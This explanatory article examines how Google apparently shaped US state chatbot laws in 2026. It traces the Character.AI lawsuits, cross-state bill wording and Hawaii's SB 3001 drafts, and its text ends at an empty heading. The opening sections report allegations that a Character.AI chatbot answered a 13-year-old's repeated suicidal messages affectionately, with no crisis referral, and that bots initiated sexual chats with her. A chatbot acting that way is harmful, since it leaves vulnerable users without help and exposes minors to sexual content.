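# Google's role in drafting US state laws on AI chatbots

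## The report, the death of Juliana Peralta and the wave of chatbot bills

An AI chatbot is a computer program that generates conversational replies to what a user types or says. Many people use chatbots to look things up or get work done. Others, many of them teenagers, talk to chatbots as they would to a friend, a partner or a counsellor. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) cites a July 2025 study by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one regularly. During 2026, state legislatures across the United States considered bills on such chatbots, most of which included special protections for children.

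On 18 September 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR published "How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country", a report by Katie McQue. Her central claim is that Google has helped shape the wording of several state chatbot laws. She also tells the story of the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide.

Google has a stake in these laws because it runs a chatbot, Gemini, and their wording helps determine what the company must do and for whom. It also has a stake because Juliana's parents sued it, along with the startup whose chatbots she had been talking to.

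### Juliana Peralta

Juliana lived in Thornton, near Denver, and was an eighth-grade honour-roll student who liked art and music. In August 2023 she downloaded Character.AI, an app on which people talk with AI-generated characters, nearly all of them created by users. Apple's App Store rated it for ages 12 and up at the time, so she did not need a parent's approval, and her parents did not know she had it. She confided in one character in particular, Hero, which was modelled on a figure in the video game *Omori*. She died on 8 November 2023, less than three months after the conversations began.

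The strongest evidence of what Juliana and Hero said to each other is the chat record of about 300 pages, which reporters at two news organisations read. *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (CBS News, 2025) reports that Juliana told Hero 55 times that she was feeling suicidal. The replies were affectionate, and *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (The Washington Post, 2025) reports that their tone stayed optimistic as her messages grew darker. Some replies gave sensible advice, such as telling the people in her life how she felt and keeping an appointment with a therapist that her mother had made for the following week. The family learned from the police report that the app was open on Juliana's phone when officers arrived.

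Juliana's mother, Cynthia Montoya, told CBS that her daughter had sexually explicit conversations with 10 to 20 chatbots on the app and started none of them. In an earlier interview for CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide* (2025), she attributed the sharp decline in Juliana's mental health to Character.AI and said confiding in Hero was no different from "telling the wall".

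Montoya and Juliana's father, William Peralta, made similar claims in their federal court complaint. They alleged that the chatbot's messages encouraged Juliana to keep returning to the app and cut her off from the people close to her. They also said the company never pointed her to crisis resources, alerted her parents or the authorities, or stopped the conversation.

The complaint gives only the parents' side, and no trial tested it, but the company's own chronology fits what they say about crisis resources. A Character.AI spokesperson confirmed to the Post that around October 2024, almost a year after Juliana's death, the app first showed a pop-up with a crisis line to users who wrote about suicide or self-harm. It is much harder to establish whether the app caused her death. Her parents said she had mild anxiety, and she had told Hero that her friends were leaving her out. Nobody can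 tell from the transcripts what would have happened without the chatbot.

The case for requiring a better response does not depend on settling that question. Christine Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told the Post that the right support at a critical moment can help a person who is considering suicide, and that a chatbot should direct them to crisis lines, professionals or trusted adults. Legislators have since written this idea into many bills as a crisis protocol, a procedure that the company must have ready for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

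### Why the family sued Google

The parents' lawyers filed the case in Denver on 16 September 2025, one of three suits they brought that day for families in Colorado and New York. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), the firm behind the suits, listed the defendants as Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The parents asked for damages and for a court order forcing changes to the app.

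Google is connected to Character Technologies through the startup's two founders. The fullest account comes from an earlier case, which Megan Garcia brought over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the history as Garcia alleged it. Shazeer and De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, and wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to found Character Technologies, which opened its chatbot to the public about a year later. In May 2023 the startup began using Google's cloud computing service, and Google received a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) in exchange.

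In August 2024, Character.AI announced that it was giving Google a non-exclusive licence to its language model technology and that both founders were returning to Google. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) likened the arrangement to recent deals by Microsoft and Amazon. Google paid $2.7 billion. Nolan reported that by January 2026 Shazeer was co-leading work on Gemini and De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

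Google signed the licence nine months after Juliana died, so the licence cannot by itself make Google answerable for what the app did in 2023. The families needed an earlier link and had two possible ones, the work on LaMDA and the cloud service, which began three months before Juliana downloaded the app.

In May 2025 the Florida court decided that links of this sort were enough for Garcia's case against Google to go forward on two theories. One treats Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial role in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Alleging only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA would have failed, because Google had made that technology public. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model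 was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised processors.

The other theory is aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The court addressed knowledge by pointing to Garcia's allegation that Google employees had researched the dangers its models posed to users. It addressed help by reasoning that Google had fitted its cloud services to the startup's needs, unlike a social media platform that offers everyone the same service. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment.

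The court ruled only on whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. Google disputed them. A spokesperson said in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component part of it. Google gave the Colorado and New York families much the same answer in September 2025, saying that it and Character.AI were separate companies and that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's models. The families' lawyers also called Character.AI's "Teen" rating in Google's app store fraudulent. Google replied that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets those ratings.

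Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle these claims before a jury heard them. Federal court filings on 7 January 2026 showed the agreement with Garcia, and the defendants also settled four other cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. One was the Peralta case, and Law360 carries the settlement news on its page for *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The parties said they had settled in principle and disclosed no terms. The filings contain no admission of liability, and judges still had to approve the agreements, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026).

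So the settlement left open how far a company like Google is liable for a chatbot that another company runs. Legal opinion on liability for AI is divided. JURIST, in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), quoted the law professor John O. McGinnis, who opposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) because he thinks it would discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. On 13 August 2026, a new suit in California again named Character Technologies, both founders and Google as defendants, according to Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* (2026).

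### From five laws to more than a hundred bills

Legislators were following these cases. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group with corporate members, counted 13 chatbot lawsuits by the spring of 2026, most of them from parents whose children had harmed themselves or tried to. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), by the group's analysts, notes that the bills closely mirrored the complaints. Design that fosters emotional dependence, missing age checks and missing parental controls come up repeatedly in both.

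Five states had passed chatbot-specific laws in 2025: Maine (LD 1727), Utah (HB 452), New Hampshire (HB 143), New York (S-3008C) and California (SB 243). The California and New York laws became models for others. Both mainly require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to take basic safety steps, such as giving a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide.

The number of bills then rose steeply. In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, plus three federal proposals. By November its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 bills in 37 states. Both parties sponsored bills, with Democrats introducing 53% of those in the spring count and Republicans 46%. The Trump administration was hostile to much state regulation of AI, but it asked Congress not to pre-empt state child-safety laws with federal law. MultiState,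 in *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), credits that request with clearing the way for both Republican and Democratic states.

Most of these bills stalled, as most bills do. Justine Gluck and Rafal Fryc compile the Forum's tracker, which lists the bills that have passed at least one legislative chamber. The late-August edition (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed fewer than thirty state bills from the 2026 sessions, eleven of which governors had signed. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted only laws on companion chatbots and found them in twelve states by 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

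A *companion chatbot* is, roughly, one designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship with its user, but each law defines the term differently. California's 2025 law defines it by what a system is capable of, so the law may cover a general-purpose assistant even if nobody sells it as a companion. New York's law defines it by how the system behaves, such as whether it retains information about the user between sessions.

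The law's duties fall on the *operator*, the person or company that makes the chatbot available to the public. For Character.AI, that would be Character Technologies. Google supplied computing power and later bought a licence, which would not obviously make it the operator, but it is plainly the operator of Gemini.

A *private right of action* lets a harmed person sue under the law without waiting for the state to act. California's 2025 law includes one. New York's law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, as Gluck and Fryc noted in their March edition.

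### How a bill becomes law, and where outsiders come in

Procedure differs from state to state, but the basic steps are the same. A legislator sponsors a bill, usually with help from the legislature's own drafting office, and introduces it. The leadership sends it to a committee, which takes testimony at a hearing, amends the bill and votes on whether to advance it. The full chamber can then amend it again before voting. The process repeats in the other chamber, except in Nebraska, which has only one. If the two chambers pass different versions, they must agree on one text before the bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it.

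The Colorado Senate passed HB 1263, a chatbot bill, by 24 votes to 11 on 11 May 2026, after adopting one amendment on sexually explicit content and rejecting another, according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026). The bill then went back to the House, which had to agree to the amendment. Cynthia Montoya thought the bill was too weak and called on Governor Jared Polis to veto it, but he signed it. Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill, HB 2311.

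Changing a few words can substantially alter a bill before it becomes law. In March, after Georgia's SB 540 had passed one chamber, Gluck and Fryc reported that it required chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to a machine. The version the governor signed requires that reminder every hour for minors and extends the three-hour reminder to everyone.

People outside the legislature can try to supply a bill's wording at nearly every step. Before the bill is introduced, a company or advocacy group can give a sponsor a finished draft. A draft offered in several states is called a model bill. Once the bill is public, the company or group can send the sponsor a marked-up copy, or testify at the hearing and ask for particular changes. Later, it can ask a legislator to offer an amendment on the floor, or press the governor for a veto.

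Testimony normally goes into the public record under the witness's name. But a sentence that a lobbyist emails to a bill's sponsor may appear in the printed bill under the sponsor's name alone, and readers of the bill can't tell who wrote it.

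## How a company's wording gets into a state bill

A company can draft a bill, edit it or endorse it. Drafting means giving a legislator text to introduce. Editing means getting changes made to text that somebody else wrote. Endorsing means telling legislators, usually in public, that the company supports the bill. An endorsement is easy to prove but doesn't change the bill's wording. Drafting and editing affect the wording, and both can happen entirely in private.

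### Five channels and the traces they leave

When a company supplies a draft, the official papers may not show it. The heading of Idaho's chatbot bill, the Idaho Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1297* (2026), attributes it to the Senate State Affairs Committee. A short explanation attached to the bill, *Statement of Purpose RS33347 / S1297* (2026), lists Senator Ben Toews and Representative Jaron Crane as contacts. Its disclaimer attributes the explanation to "a proponent of the bill" without naming the proponent. The *Minutes Senate State Affairs Committee* (2026) record what Toews said about the bill's aim when he first presented it on 13 February, but nothing about its origin.

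Outside groups sometimes disclose that they helped write a bill. At a Nebraska hearing on 9 February, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a small nonprofit that helps lawmakers write AI policy, said he had worked with Senators Tanya Storer and Carolyn Bosn to develop their bill, LB 1083 (Nebraska Legislature, *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026*, 2026). California has an established way to disclose this. It calls the legislator who carries a bill its "author" and the outside group behind it its "sponsor". An Assembly analysis names Common Sense Media as the sponsor of AB 1064, a children's chatbot bill that the governor vetoed in 2025.

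Testimony is much easier to trace. Elizabeth Criner spoke for Google in support of Idaho's S 1297 at a Senate committee hearing on 20 February, and the Idaho Legislature's *Minutes Senate State Affairs Committee* (2026) record no other witness on the bill. The legislature's *Minutes House Business Committee* (2026) also list her as the only witness on it at the House committee's hearing on 25 March. The governor signed the bill on 31 March.

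Google also testified in Arizona. *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace* (Sievers, 2026) reported that Collin Larson, who leads a team building AI products at Google, told a House committee on 12 February that the company supported HB 2311 and already had all of the bill's safeguards in place. That may help explain the support, since the bill would require little change from Google but would make competitors without those safeguards add them.

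In February, Larson endorsed the bill as it stood then. The Arizona Senate later extended the AI disclosure from minors to all account holders and added a long series of limits on digital identification, which its *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311* sets out. Larson's testimony therefore doesn't show what Google thought of the version that the governor vetoed on 19 June.

A company can also ask for specific changes to a bill's text. If it asks in written testimony, the request goes on file, and anyone can compare it with later versions of the bill. Google's representative suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing on 18 March, according to *Six states, one playbook*, Transformer's March article comparing chatbot bills.

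Much of the bargaining happens clause by clause in meetings. Lobbying registrations generally identify the lobbyist and the client, and some states also ask for bill numbers and positions, but registrations don't normally include the wording a lobbyist proposed. Sometimes another legislator finds out who wanted a change by asking. When Storer offered an amendment to LB 1083 that excluded customer-service chatbots and similar business tools, Senator Bob Hallstrom asked whose concerns it addressed. She said several industries had raised the point and the banks had led the conversation.

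A trade association's letter or testimony is public, but it does not show which member asked for what. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* describes how Chamber of Progress, an association funded by companies including Google, Apple and Amazon, campaigned against AB 1064. The association's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, argued in a San Diego newspaper that the bill's definition of an AI companion would cover almost any AI tool. His article circulated in the California legislature, and a separate coalition of AI startups made the same argument in its advertisements.

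A company can also work against a bill without taking an official position on it. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reported that Google organised opposition behind the scenes to AB 566, a California bill meant to make it easier for people to stop businesses from selling or sharing their data. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill openly. In Colorado, the General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026) does not list Google among the witnesses at the House hearing on HB 1263. Given what Google reportedly did in California, its absence is only weak evidence that it stayed out of the Colorado bill, although the California case concerned blocking a bill rather than writing one.

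### Six bills and an Oregon law

Transformer's comparison is the main public argument that somebody coordinated the 2026 bills. Transformer compared six of them, from Arizona (HB 2311), Colorado (HB 1263), Georgia (SB 540), Hawaii (SB 3001), Idaho (S 1297) and Nebraska (LB 1185), with Oregon's SB 1546, which had passed earlier in March. All six had a structure like Oregon's, with basic duties for the operator, such as making clear that the chatbot is not human, and special protections for minors.

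Transformer found three main differences from Oregon's bill:

- Every bill except Georgia's had a carve-out for chatbots housed within another service. Transformer thought this could exempt popular chatbots from companies such as Google and Meta.
- The bills limited who could take an operator to court. The most restrictive left enforcement to the attorney general alone.
- The bills used careful wording about when an operator must treat a user as a child. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor.

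Google had publicly backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. With Criner's testimony in Idaho, that makes four of the six.

Transformer concluded that the similarity of the carve-outs "suggests they were coordinated in some form". It asked Google and the sponsors about the carve-outs and Google's part in the bills, but none responded. Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had no doubt and described a "well-documented playbook" in which lobbyists supply full bill texts and amendments, then use proxy groups to create the appearance of local support.

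Koustubh Bagchi, a vice president at Chamber of Progress, an association that has Google as a member, said he had not seen any model bill. But he said Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. His account fits the pattern Transformer found. If a company asks for the same few clauses wherever it lobbies, those clauses will appear in several states even if it never gives anyone a complete draft. Neither Connolly nor Bagchi produced a document, and both have a side in the dispute.

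There is also reason to doubt that the industry had a single plan. Bagchi's association, one of Google's own trade associations, criticised the Hawaii wording on when a user counts as a minor, so the two disagreed if Google wanted that clause. The association thought it could push companies into verifying ages or collecting too much data about users. Child-safety advocates criticised the same kind of wording as a loophole.

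Transformer says that the regulations typically require operators to report to state authorities when they refer users to mental health resources. But Nebraska's bill, Idaho's bill and the version of HB 2311 that the Arizona House passed did not include that duty. BillTrack50's *AZ HB2311* (2026) lists the Arizona bill as introduced on 15 January, and Nebraska's LB 1185 followed six days later, so their sponsors could not have copied the law that Oregon passed in March. They might have used an earlier version of it, or all the drafters might have worked from an older text.

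### Nebraska: from LB 1185 to LB 525

The full transcript of a Nebraska hearing shows what a sponsor said when a colleague asked where his bill came from. Senator Eliot Bostar introduced LB 1185, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, on 21 January. On 9 February he presented it to the Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee, of which he was a member.

Before any other witness spoke, Senator Brad von Gillern mentioned a letter he had just received. He asked who TechNet was, whether it had brought Bostar the bill, and what the impetus for the bill had been. TechNet is a national trade association of technology companies. Bostar answered the last question, saying the impetus was "my own interest in the subject" and citing troubling events involving chatbots and a wish to protect children. He said he had then worked "with the industry" and people around it to find "the right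 kinds of statutory solutions".

Bostar openly acknowledged here that companies helped work out the bill's contents, but he did not say which companies or whether any of them had supplied text. He never answered yes or no to the question about TechNet, and nobody on the committee pressed him. He said nothing more about the bill's origin in his closing remarks.

He had also distributed an amendment, AM2027, which he said came from his office's work with "industry and other stakeholders". He said its several changes would make the bill clearer for operators and keep it to its intended scope without weakening its safeguards.

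Google's representative, Tim Hruza, was the first witness in support. He read from a letter by Kate Charlet, who could not attend. Charlet praised the bill's safeguards against sexual content and romantic personas, its disclosure rules, its ban on unpredictable rewards and its tools for parents. She wrote that Google already referred users in crisis to services such as suicide hotlines, and that the bill would hold every operator to that standard. Hruza thanked Bostar, the bill's sponsor, for the conversations they had had "since its introduction" on 21 January, nineteen days before the hearing. He said these had been face to face, but did not say whether they had also talked before the bill was introduced.

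Tech Nebraska, which is part of the state chamber of commerce, and the Greater Omaha Chamber testified next. Both praised the bill for not allowing private lawsuits and for protecting companies that develop the underlying models. The Omaha chamber's lobbyist began by saying that her testimony would be "pretty similar" to the previous speaker's. Chambers of commerce routinely oppose private rights of action, and these two needed no prompting from Google to do so, though Connolly might see them as proxy groups. The only other supporter to speak was the clinical psychologist Mary Pipher, who had not planned to testify. She was worried about children using chatbots as therapists and being exposed to sexual material, and she did not mention enforcement.

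The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists no opponents, which somewhat overstates the agreement. At the hearing, the committee chair announced that the committee had received twelve letters in favour of the bill, one against and one neutral. The statement also lists Sean Owings, a state employee speaking for himself, as a proponent, but in the transcript he calls himself neutral and criticises the bill for its cost and for exempting tools that businesses use internally. Still, no organisation testified against the bill. A speaker from Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, testified that afternoon for a different bill, Storer's LB 1083.

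The committee voted 8-0 to advance LB 1185 with an amendment, AM 2094. One change excluded chatbots that a business uses solely for customer service. Tech Nebraska had asked for a similar exclusion at the hearing. Another change made the attorney general's enforcement optional, replacing "shall enforce" with "may enforce". A third defined the operator as anyone who makes a chatbot available to the public, whereas the original bill required that the operator also develop it. This widened the bill, since a company can run a chatbot on a model it bought from someone else.

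By mid-March LB 1185 had not moved for a month, and Transformer described it as the only one of the six that seemed likely to fail in committee. Legislators rescued the text by adding it to LB 525, a bill on the privacy of farm data that the committee's chair had introduced at the governor's request. The combined bill passed 49 to 0, according to Claw Times, and the governor approved it on 14 April. The unanimous vote is a poor measure of support for the chatbot rules, because nobody could vote for the farm data provisions without them.

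Sections 12 to 18 of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) closely follow the January draft, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1185* (2026), apart from the committee's amendments and a few small additions. Both bills have the same exclusion for features inside other software and the same test for when a user counts as a minor, and both rule out private lawsuits. Whoever wrote the January draft therefore wrote most of these sections, which are now Nebraska law, but the public record contains less about that stage than about any other.

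### What matching wording can prove

The Nebraska, Idaho and Arizona bills are clearly related. All three regulate a program that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction through textual, visual, or aural communications", with only minor differences in punctuation. All three forbid operators to give minors "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals". They also list the same four kinds of statement that might make a child think the chatbot is human, in the same order, from claims of sentience to role-played romances between adults and minors.

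The differences are small by comparison. Idaho's original bill required a crisis protocol for suicidal thoughts but did not mention self-harm, and it had extra exclusions for business software. The House-passed version of the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2311* (2026) also excluded chatbots that only help people shop.

Matches this close mean that somebody copied somebody else or that several people worked from one source. That source could have been another state's law rather than a company, because legislators often borrow from other states. California's SB 243, public since 2025, already required disclosure when a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. It also required the three-hour reminder for minors and "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit images. A legislative drafter in Idaho or Nebraska could have found these provisions without speaking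 to a lobbyist.

Nearly identical wording in two state bills doesn't prove that the same lobbyist supplied it to both. The customer-service exclusion that Nebraska's committee added matches a sentence in the Arizona bill almost word for word, including the phrase "customer service account information". New York's 2025 law on AI companions contains nearly the same sentence, so either state could have taken it from there.

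Other similarities are even weaker evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) notes that most of the bills it reviewed gave enforcement powers to the attorney general, so the presence of that power in several states is little indication of who wrote them. A complete ban on private lawsuits is more distinctive. *Smart ALECs take on AI*, from the newsletter AZ AI Agenda, connects HB 2311 with the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing that writes model laws for state legislators. It bases the connection on their shared preference for narrow rules aimed at specific harms, which is not evidence that the group drafted the bill.

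The passages that deserve the most attention are absent from the California and New York laws. They include the exclusion for a chatbot that is a feature within another program and the phrase "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty." Both appear in all three of these bills, and both are useful to large technology companies. The shared passages suggest that the bills came from a common draft or that sponsors in one state copied those in another. Toews told his committee that several other states were taking up the same subject, so he evidently knew of similar bills. Meta could also benefit from the exclusion for embedded chatbots, according to Transformer.

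### The advocates' model bill

Critics of these bills have their own ready-made wording. In January, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) published the model bill *People-First Chatbot Bill* for three advocacy organisations, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay. Dozens of groups endorsed it, including the Young People's Alliance, whose executive director, Sam Hiner, criticised Hawaii's bill in Transformer's article and was promoting an alternative to it.

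The three authors are open about the document's purpose. They give their names and email addresses, offer to help legislators adapt the text, and leave square brackets where each state should insert its own details. They also explain that they reused language from existing laws and proposals wherever possible, so even a word-for-word match with their bill might come from an older text.

The model bill differs from the Nebraska, Idaho and Arizona bills on most of the points in dispute:

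| | Nebraska, Idaho and Arizona bills | People-First Chatbot Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots inside other software | Excluded if the other software is not itself a conversational AI service | No exclusion |
| When the operator must treat a user as a minor | It has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty | It knows or should know from the circumstances |
| Reminders that the chatbot is AI | For minors, a constant notice, or one at the start and every three hours | For everyone, at the start, every hour and whenever the user asks |
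| Lawsuits by users | Not under these bills | Allowed for several kinds of violation |

The model bill also treats chatbots as products and makes providers liable for injuries even if they took all reasonable care. BillTrack50 (2026) summarises a similar Arizona bill, HB 2737, as treating chatbots as products, making providers responsible for injuries and letting users sue. Eight Democrats sponsored the Arizona bill, and its last recorded action was a second reading on 21 January.

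The resemblance and the advocates' offer of help make it plausible that they wrote HB 2737. But the summary does not identify the drafter, and product liability for chatbots was already a common idea among people suing AI companies. The same caution should apply to crediting Google with LB 1185. The advocates published their draft under their own names, so readers can compare it with a bill. No equivalent published draft from Google appears in the Nebraska or Idaho papers.

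### What would count as proof

To prove that a company drafted a bill's wording, a researcher would want a company text dated before the bill, an email sending that text to the sponsor, or an admission by the company or the sponsor. Matching language can then show how much of the company's text survived. Without any of that evidence, matching language can show that two bills share a source, but not who wrote it.

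Editing is easier to establish. The evidence would be a company's request for a particular change, followed by a version of the bill that makes it. This evidence is stronger if nobody else was asking for the same change. The Nebraska record doesn't show this for Google. Hruza and Bostar talked, and Bostar offered changes he had worked out with industry, but the transcript doesn't tie any particular change to Google. Tech Nebraska made the public request for the customer-service exclusion.

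The private messages that might settle the matter are difficult to obtain. Nebraska's public records law, reprinted in LB 525, protects a legislator's correspondence and records of telephone calls about legislative work. Apart from a limited exception for audits of the legislature, the public can see such correspondence only if the legislator explicitly agrees. Bostar could therefore release any drafts or emails he received about LB 1185, but a reporter could not force him to. At least some papers are easier to obtain in Idaho, where the Senate committee's minutes state that sign-in sheets, testimony and related materials are kept on file at the Legislative Services Library after the session.

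## Hawaii: what Google asked for and what became law

In Hawaii, unlike in Nebraska, Google put its requested edits in writing, often with page and line numbers. The legislature published that testimony and every draft of the bill, SB 3001, so anyone can compare Google's requests with the later drafts.

Each Hawaii committee that changes a bill issues a new numbered draft, labelled "SD" in the Senate, "HD" in the House and "CD" in the conference committee, where members of both chambers settle their differences. SB 3001, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), kept its original title through SD 1, SD 2, HD 1, HD 2, HD 3 and CD 1. BillTrack50 lists eight Democratic senators as sponsors. Two of them, Jarrett Keohokalole and Karl Rhoads, chaired committees that later rewrote the bill. Both chambers passed CD 1 on 6 May, and Governor Josh Green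 signed it as Act 248 on 14 July.

### Google's testimony of 10 February

Nahelani Parsons submitted three pages of written testimony for Google in support of the bill for the 10 February hearing. The legislature publishes the written testimony for each hearing as a single file, and Parsons's pages are in the file that opens with *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

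Parsons argued that legislation could set a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry, and Google had told Nebraska's senators much the same the day before. She said she supported SB 3001 because it required measures against sexually explicit content and against romantic or sentient personas for minors, made operators tell minors that they were talking to an AI, banned rewards meant to keep them chatting, and gave parents tools to manage their children's use.

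She also described the safeguards Gemini already had for users under 18. Google had designed the chatbot to help prevent claims of sentience and simulated human relationships, so that minors would not become emotionally dependent on it. Other guardrails covered sexually explicit content, harassment and instructions for dangerous activities. Gemini gave a crisis service referral to users of any age who seemed to be expressing suicidal thoughts. Parsons said Google had consulted child development experts inside and outside the company, but she gave no figures for how well the safeguards work.

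In her summary, she praised the bill for giving tools to the parents of children under 13, but the draft set the cutoff at 16, and the age 13 doesn't appear in any version of SB 3001. She repeated the same line in her testimony for three later hearings. Google probably wrote the passage for use in more than one state.

Parsons ended by requesting eight amendments, two of them about timing. Under the draft, operators had to tell minors that they were talking to an AI, either with a permanent notice or with a notice at the start of each session and a reminder every hour. Google wanted the reminder every three hours, as in California and New York, to avoid "an unworkable patchwork" of state laws. It also wanted a year to prepare before the law took effect.

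Google asked the committees to delete three duties. The first was to maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Google said this was not technically feasible and was duplicative, because the bill already required a protocol for responding to users who raised those subjects. The other two were to warn users that the service might not suit minors and to notify them of the operator's duty of care and liability. Google said both provisions were unclear.

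Google also asked for two more changes that would have narrowed the bill's coverage. The draft protected people who used a chatbot without an account, and Google said operators could meet the bill's requirements only for logged-in users. The draft also covered chatbots "integrated into" other platforms and programs. Google objected that this would include the AI features in Google Maps, which help people find new places, and Gemini in Google Docs, which can summarise a long document.

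Google's remaining requests were to amend the clause on parental tools and to delete a sentence that made any violation an unfair or deceptive practice. Google said that sentence amounted to a private right of action.

### What the first draft already contained

Several features that benefit technology companies were in the bill before Google testified. The January draft said that it created no private right of action. It protected the developer of an AI model from liability when a third party built a chatbot with that model. It applied most of its protections for minors only when the operator knew, or had reasonable certainty, that a user was under 18. It also let operators use the permanent notice in place of hourly reminders, so those that chose the notice would never have to remind a child to take a break.

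The draft also exempted a chatbot that was a feature within another program, if that program was not itself a conversational AI service. This contradicted the "integrated into" wording a few lines earlier in the same definition. Gemini in Google Docs, for example, seemed to be covered by one passage and exempt under the other.

The contradiction probably arose because Hawaii added the wider coverage to a shared text that already contained the exemption. The bill's basic definition and its ban on unpredictable rewards are nearly identical to those in the Nebraska, Idaho and Arizona bills. Those three bills also had the three-hour interval. At least two of Google's requests would therefore have brought Hawaii's bill closer to the other states' bills, which fits Koustubh Bagchi's remark that Google was consistent about what it wanted.

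### The Senate drafts

The two Senate committees that received Google's testimony reported SD 1 nine days later, according to FastDemocracy (2026). The text published by the Hawaii State Legislature grants six of Google's eight requests:

- The reminder for minors comes every three hours.
- Only people with an account or profile count as users.
- The definition no longer mentions chatbots integrated into other products.
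- The duty to prevent suicide and self-harm content is gone.
- So are the notices about suitability for minors and about liability.
- The main section takes effect on 1 July 2027, about a year after the expected signing.

The committees also rewrote the clause on parental tools, removing the cutoff at age 16. They rejected only the request to delete the sentence on unfair or deceptive practices.

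The committees gave their reasons in the Hawaii Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026). They wanted to remove "duplicative and vague provisions", refine definitions and bring the bill "into parity with other states". They called the duty to prevent suicide-related content duplicative, as Google had. Google had also cited parity with other states in arguing for the three-hour interval. Nobody else who submitted written testimony for that hearing had asked for any of the six changes. This is good evidence that Google's testimony affected SD 1, although the committees did not credit any change to a particular witness.

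The attorney general's office, not Google, recommended what was arguably the largest cut to the protections for minors. The January draft required reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from making statements that would lead a minor to think it was human, including claims of sentience, simulated emotional dependence and romantic innuendo. The office said this clause might violate the right to free speech, and the committees deleted it. Google had named the same safeguard as a reason to support the bill.

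State agencies got other wording into SD 1. The committees adopted the attorney general's definition of "sexually objectify" and a new rule against chatbots passing as human when someone is seeking help in a crisis. The Office of Consumer Protection had asked for limits on data collection like those in House Bill 1782. The committees added such limits for minors and a ban on using their data for targeted advertising.

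The only opponent that day was Aidgentic, a small company that helps other businesses adopt AI. It argued that the bill put responsibility on the wrong companies. It said that firms such as Google and OpenAI train the models and control their core safeguards, while the small businesses that build chatbots on those models cannot guarantee the output.

Google returned on 4 March with two requests for the Senate Judiciary Committee, both in the file that opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Written Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). Google wanted to extend the liability shield for model developers to chatbots that a third party "made available to the public". It also proposed a definition of targeted advertising that excluded advertisements based on what people did on the operator's own websites and apps. That would have been a large exception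 for Google, which has many websites and apps.

The committee adopted neither request and voted 5-0 for a stricter bill. According to the Hawaii Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078* (2026), the committee extended the data limits, including the advertising ban, from minors to all users. The Office of Consumer Protection had asked for this change and supplied a long definition of personal data. Hawaii State Legislature records show that SD 2 includes most of that definition word for word, along with a sentence from the attorney general's office on unfair or deceptive practices.

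### HB 1782 and the fight in the House

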